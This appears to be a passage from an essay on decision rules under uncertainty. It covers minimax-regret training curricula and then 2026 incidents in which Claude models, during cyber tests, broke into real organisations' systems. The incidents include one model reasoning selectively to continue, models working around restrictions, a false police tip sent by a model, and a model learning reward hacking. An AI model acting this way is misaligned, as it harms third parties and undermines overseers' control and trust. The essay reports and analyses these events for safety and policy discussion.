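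Picking worlds at random has a different weakness, because it rewards a good average. Dennis and colleagues describe five worlds in which one policy always earns 75. Each of five specialised policies earns 100 in four worlds but fails completely in the remaining one, earning 0, for an average of 80. Minimax regret selects the policy that always earns 75, because its largest regret is 25 instead of 100. This is an improvement only if a complete failure is worse than the lost points reflect.

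### A second agent as the measure of regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible result in each maze, which Dennis and colleagues estimated with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, the picker builds a maze and both agents try it several times. The picker's reward is the second agent's best result minus the first agent's average. If the maze is impossible, both agents score zero, so the picker's reward is also zero.

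The picker gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't, because the agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly. With a limit of 250 steps, a solution in 50 steps received a reward of 0.82 and one in 200 steps received 0.28. As the first agent improves, the picker has to build harder mazes, so the difficulty increases without anyone planning it.

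The training mazes had 169 free squares and up to 50 blocks, and the agents could see only a small area around them. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with choosing mazes at random and with a method that chose mazes to minimise reward. They then tested five separately trained agents per method on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts per agent.

| Training method | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
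|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 0% | 0% |
| Minimising reward (maximin) | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED (minimax regret) | 40% | 18% |

All three methods did well in simple rooms. PAIRED had an advantage only in hard mazes, and even there it failed more often than it succeeded. In another test, the picker could push against the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the researchers gradually raised the picker's strength over 300 rounds of training. Once it reached full strength, the picker that minimised reward kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

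Later methods did better without a picker that learns to build mazes. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) generated mazes at random, kept those with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent only on these. After 250 million steps, its agents outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. In a car-racing game, PAIRED did worse than random picking because its picker found tracks that suited the second driver, and the first driver learned habits that failed even on simple tracks. Under minimax regret, the choice can depend on which other options are available, and here it depended on what the second driver happened to be good at.

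*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to the mazes it has kept. In mazes much larger than any in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the method of Jiang and colleagues. The successful agents had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall. On extremely difficult terrain, a simulated two-legged walker trained with ACCEL succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% and 2% for the two rival methods.

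### The cheese in the corner

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the wall is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training an agent to minimise its maximum regret can prevent this. In the paper's main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese.

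Ordinary training can provably leave the mouse with the wrong goal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes, and training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best average, so training can stop there. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, that mouse may get almost no reward.

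Minimax regret minimizes the mouse's largest regret in any maze, so rare mazes count as much as common ones. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of nearly 1 in some rare mazes, so it fails by a wide margin. A mouse whose largest regret is within 0.02 of the minimum loses at most 0.02 on any mixture of the mazes. The proof of this bound assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze.

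The experiments used three kinds of maze. Depending on the run, 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training mazes separated the two goals. The researchers then tested the agents on mazes that mostly separated the goals.

| Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed with random picking | Share needed with ACCEL and exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% | 0.001% or less |
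| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish that usually holds it | About 1% | 0.001% or less |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% | 0.001% or less |

In the corner mazes, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the training mazes distinguished it from the wrong one. In the dish mazes, random picking with very few such mazes did worse even after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. But the regret-based methods still left some positions where the mouse did not go to the cheese.

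Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried pickers that minimised reward. In most runs with the corner mazes, about 80% of the mazes these pickers kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward. This is the failure shown in the table of three mazes, and it happened even though most of the available mazes were solvable.

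### Estimating regret

The best results in the 2025 experiments relied on exact regret, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were small. For the key and chest mazes, their program checked 21,600 possible orders of collection in each maze. Nobody can calculate exact regret for a robot in a crowded building. A designer who could calculate the best behaviour everywhere would also have much less need to train an agent.

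The practical alternative was to estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average from its best result in the same maze. This worked fairly well for the cheese but badly for the keys. An agent rarely opened all the chests by luck when there were only a few of them, so its best result was too low and its regret looked small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random picking.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in simulated robot navigation. The two most common estimates of regret tracked it poorly and were more closely related to how often the robot succeeded. The robot therefore spent much of its training in mazes it had already mastered. Exact regret worked well when restricted to solvable mazes, so the researchers attributed the problem to the estimates rather than the theory.

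Researchers proposed picking training mazes by "learnability", p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a maze the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves. To test the method, they sampled 10,000 solvable mazes and looked at the ones where each agent did worst. Agents trained on learnable mazes did better on these than agents trained on mazes picked by estimated regret.

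But learnability loses part of what made regret useful for unfamiliar dangers. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese at the other end of the maze. Its success rate there is 0, so learnability is also 0, although regret is close to 1. The maze therefore gets the same learnability score as an impossible one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

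Researchers are still working on both approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because regret cannot be computed exactly in complex worlds. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the usual estimates of regret still miss challenging mazes, especially in larger environments, and propose a new estimate that finds more of them.

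### When the largest regret cannot fall

The picker can choose badly even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. This is a small version of the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the agent can start again. The best it can do is toss a coin, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in both mazes.

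Ordinary mazes in this example have a regret of at most 0.9, so the picker keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn. As a result, the agent never gets good at the ordinary mazes. The agent still satisfies minimax regret, because that rule depends only on the largest regret. The extra benefit of a second treatment in the lake example made no difference under minimax regret for the same reason.

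Beukman and colleagues tested this with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling it earns 1 and pulling any other loses 1. In some rounds the agent can see which lever is correct, and in the rest it can't and the gains and losses are ten times larger. When the correct lever is hidden, guessing earns about −9.7 on average and the best possible score is 10, so the regret is 19.7 and no policy can reduce it. When the correct lever is visible, the regret is never more than 2. The picker almost always chose rounds where the correct lever was hidden, and the agent went on guessing even when it could see the correct lever.

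To prevent stalling, Beukman and colleagues train the agent in stages. After the first stage, the picker excludes any world that the agent can't tell apart from those already used, and looks for the world with the largest regret among the rest. The agent keeps its earlier behaviour in the excluded worlds. With this change, the agent pulled the correct lever whenever it could see the answer. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stalling had not been a major problem in earlier tests, partly because inexact estimates of regret hide it. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve.

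Training is also not guaranteed to reach a minimax regret policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) restates that the proofs assume an equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the picker could do better by changing its strategy. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that this equilibrium is hard to reach because the agent learns from what the picker chooses, and the picker makes its next choice in response to the agent's behaviour.

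### Inside and outside the simulator

A method for picking training worlds is limited to those the simulator can produce. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods can't be expected to prepare an agent for conditions outside that set.

The 2025 experiments included a mild version of this problem. When none of the training mazes separated the two goals, ACCEL worked only if its random changes could create such mazes, for example by moving the cheese. Changing only the walls was not enough. The researchers did not have to specify which mazes mattered, which is an advantage when nobody knows where an agent will go wrong, but they did have to make the position of the cheese adjustable.

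The reward also has to be correct in the rare worlds, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Smashing the vase carried no penalty in the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, so the robot smashing it in a room would not have led a picker that maximised regret to choose that room.

Within these limits, the experiments partly answer the objection that worst-case rules paralyse decision-makers. Maximin stopped the agents from learning, but minimax regret did not, because it doesn't count a loss that no policy could have avoided. That reasoning doesn't depend on a simulator, and it is also why minimax regret let the ministry treat a lake that might be doomed anyway.

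The evidence that an agent can learn this way comes only from simulation, where the agent can fail in the same maze thousands of times and a second agent can show what was possible there. A ministry has only one lake and will never observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently. It can still use minimax regret, but it has to estimate the regrets without practice.

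## Decisions by AI developers and legislators in 2025 and 2026

Failure in a simulator is harmless only if the simulator has no connection to the real world. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its safety tests had such a connection. In the same period, the company was deciding who could use its most capable models, and members of Congress were drafting bills about who should make those decisions.

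### Tests that reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden data. Developers use them to learn how well a model can hack, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, but neither company knew.

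Anthropic began checking its test runs for unauthorised access only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a seventh. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all seven.

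| Model | What it did | What it took its situation to be | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Kept stating that it was in a simulation | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's database |
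| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, then realised it was real and stopped | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September | Unauthorised access |

By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

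Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A rule that ignored chances of harm below 1 in 10,000 would have allowed every run. In the same way, Stefánsson's regulator approves each pesticide and ends up with a dangerous set.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a far higher rate when it tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates are hard to compare, because many of the 141,006 runs may never have used the internet. The Institute had also switched on internet access deliberately, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but it did not know what the model would do with that access.

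### Ignorance or disregard of evidence

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to the models' ignorance. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to think that everything they found was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a similar account, in which the environment accidentally gave the model false information that the model accepted as true.

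By September Anthropic had changed its mind, above all about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Researchers restarted the model from several points in the run and altered the evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model pieces of the original evidence without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to judge the systems real.

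Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Suppose solving the exercise is worth 10 and attacking a real organisation costs 1,000.

| | Simulation | Real internet |
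|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −1,000 |
| Stop and ask | 0 | 0 |

Stopping is the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret. Under expected utility, continuing is better only if the chance that the internet is real is below about 1%, so a model that was 95% sure it was in a simulation should still have stopped. Mythos 5 several times reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. If only success in the exercise mattered, continuing would earn 10 in both columns, and the model would have no reason to find out whether the internet was real.

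Giving a model more information helps when it is unaware of a hazard, but helps less when it disregards one. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to tell how they would behave on real systems.

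Anthropic also knew about some of the hazards but not others. Nobody there knew about the open connection, and the company had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and could not be solved within its limits. It had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but underestimated how serious these hazards could become.

In the exercise, the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently had no working way to abandon its task, no fallback, and no mentor to ask.

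### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. Models ran commands on an outside server, reached restricted data, got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages, and submitted sensitive forms. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

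In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact details blank and sent the form.

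According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the case is closer to ignorance than the Mythos 5 incident was. The people who wrote the instructions had listed the hazards they could think of, much as the designers of Safety Gym decided which contacts would count as unsafe.

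A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones. Claude could, for example, have been allowed to fill in forms without submitting them. But a model restricted in this way would have practised less of what its users will ask it to do.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The harm was therefore small, but no precaution by Anthropic had limited it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company did not discover the tip until September 28 and notified the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

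### Access off until the monitors work

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This resembles the burden of proof in the Wingspread Statement, because access stays off until someone shows that it is safe enough. However, Anthropic set the standard of proof itself and also judges whether its monitoring meets that standard.

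The measure is a broader version of one from the summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of the riskier training for several weeks. It restarted most of this work once it had new monitors and better isolation, but kept some training environments closed until people could review them. The pauses delayed work, and tests without internet access may miss behaviour that appears only on real systems.

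Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules. They should run evaluations without internet access by default and check the isolation before each one. Before they begin, they should have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should make sure the task can be solved, since models tend to look for other routes when they cannot solve a task. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if somebody makes the statement false by leaving a connection open by mistake.

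These rules mostly guard against hazards that have already appeared. In Anthropic's tests, its new tools blocked every case in the October report, but the company chose those cases because it already knew about them. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

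OpenAI's new system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they have not resolved the alert by then, according to Fortune (2026). The model therefore stops if nobody reaches a judgement in time, just as an agent can be designed to abstain when it has nobody to ask. This safeguard still requires the system to recognise the activity as worrying.

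### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. Above a certain threshold, the policy requires AI Safety Level 3, which includes stronger protection against theft of the model and measures to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *System Card* (2025) describes the tests Anthropic ran under this policy before the release.

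Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional". The company therefore put the burden of proof on the claim that weaker safeguards were enough. It did not require proof of safety before release, which would have been a much stronger precaution. The decision resembles Peterson's precautionary rule for beliefs.

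In *Claude 4 You*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends the timing of Anthropic's safeguards. He argues that if Anthropic might need them soon, it needs them now, because that is how real catastrophic risk works. The argument is good for safeguards that would be useless after a catastrophe. But almost any safeguard might be needed soon, so the argument also requires some limit on how burdensome a safeguard can be.

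The main drawback in this case was false alarms. CyberScoop reports that the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model at the same level, could mistakenly flag normal content. When they interrupted a conversation, users could continue it with an older model that posed less risk. By then Anthropic had cut the false alarm rate to a tenth of what it had been when the company first described the safeguards, and to half of what it had been when Opus 4 was released.

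Sunstein's break-even method shows why doubt can be enough to justify costs like these. Suppose false alarms cost users $10 million and an attack would cause $10 billion in damage. The safeguards are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic could think a reduction of that size plausible without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. Someone who thought the model harmless, or the safeguards easy to evade, could reasonably disagree.

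### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack, and gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic acted this time on evidence of a dangerous ability, whereas with Opus 4 it had acted because it could not rule one out.

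In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to restrict access. Defenders need to find a flaw to repair it, while attackers also have to exploit it, so a model that is much better only at exploiting flaws favours attackers. Restricting access gives defenders time to catch up.

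But a seven-month lead also limits what a restriction can achieve. If the trend continued, ordinary progress would produce models with the same ability seven months later, whether or not Anthropic released this one. The benefit depends on how many flaws the chosen organisations repair in the meantime. Everyone else, including defenders Anthropic did not choose, has to work without the model.

The restriction was also aimed at people who might misuse the model rather than at what the model might do by itself. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases in one coding test, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic nevertheless urged the organisations in Project Glasswing not to leave the model unmonitored. In February, the company had discarded three days of the model's training after seeing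 signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task.

In the month of the restricted release, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams paused most new features. Restricting a release cannot prevent harm during the tests that come before it, and the company later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

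Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The underlying ability was still there, so Anthropic relied on these safeguards to justify general use. It has since reported that they would have blocked the attacks by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the internal research model. This is evidence for the decision, though Anthropic ran the check itself, after the fact and on cases it already knew.

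Some critics thought the safeguards went too far. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, in this case without showing users when it did so. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic soon agreed to make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its safeguards.

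A hidden safeguard also produces less of the evidence that Randall wants from a precaution, because users can't report a mistake if they don't know the safeguard affected them.

Others think that developers should not check their own work. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures in October but said they showed the need for independent verification. By then, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff to investigate the capture-the-flag incidents.

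### Two bills in Congress

Developers can also slow down individually, but each one then bears the disadvantages alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither is stopping. Anthropic says it would support a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

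Congress has not passed a law on the most capable models. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares the main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards.

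| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who mainly has to make the case | The developer, for release | The government, for blocking the model |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The model waits for approval | The developer can release the model |
| Main danger of error | Holding back safe models | Letting out dangerous ones |

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 95 are safe and 5 are dangerous, and the regulator's tests give these results:

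| Test result | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Looks safe | 60 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 33 | 3 |
| Looks dangerous | 2 | 2 |

If developers need approval and the regulator refuses it in inconclusive cases, 60 models reach the public and all of them are safe. If the regulator must instead show that a model is dangerous in order to block it, 96 models reach the public and 3 of them are dangerous. Requiring approval therefore holds back 33 more safe models to stop 3 more dangerous ones, which is better if the average harm from a dangerous model is more than 11 times the average loss from holding back a safe one. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and a regulator who approved models on weak evidence would remove much of the difference between the bills.

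The incidents of 2026 are an argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, because developers have most of the evidence. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, which no outsider could have done without its help. A regulator who has to prove danger depends on the company for evidence, and the company may be better off not looking for it. Critics of chemicals policy made the same complaint about manufacturers who did not test their products.

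Developers may be unable to prove that a model is safe even if it is. Anthropic says that designing tests to show how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. A strict regulator could then hold back useful models for years, which is the kind of harm that worries Sunstein. A lenient regulator might approve any model that passed tests for known hazards, but CFCs would have passed such tests in 1950.

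The same uncertainty is a reason not to write binding standards yet. Like Anthropic's security work, standards written in early 2026 might well have focused on misuse and missed the danger from the tests themselves. Trahan's approach would let the regulator learn before setting any requirements. But the government would have to recognise a danger before it could block a model, and by then the model might already be in wide use.

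Approval before release would not have prevented the capture-the-flag incidents, because they happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release. If developers had to produce more evidence, they would probably run more of these tests, and each badly isolated test would add to the danger. Government testers can make mistakes too, as the UK institute did.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability could cover harm during tests, and nobody would have to prove in advance that a model was safe or dangerous. But it would do little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Victims would also need to know what happened to them, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them.
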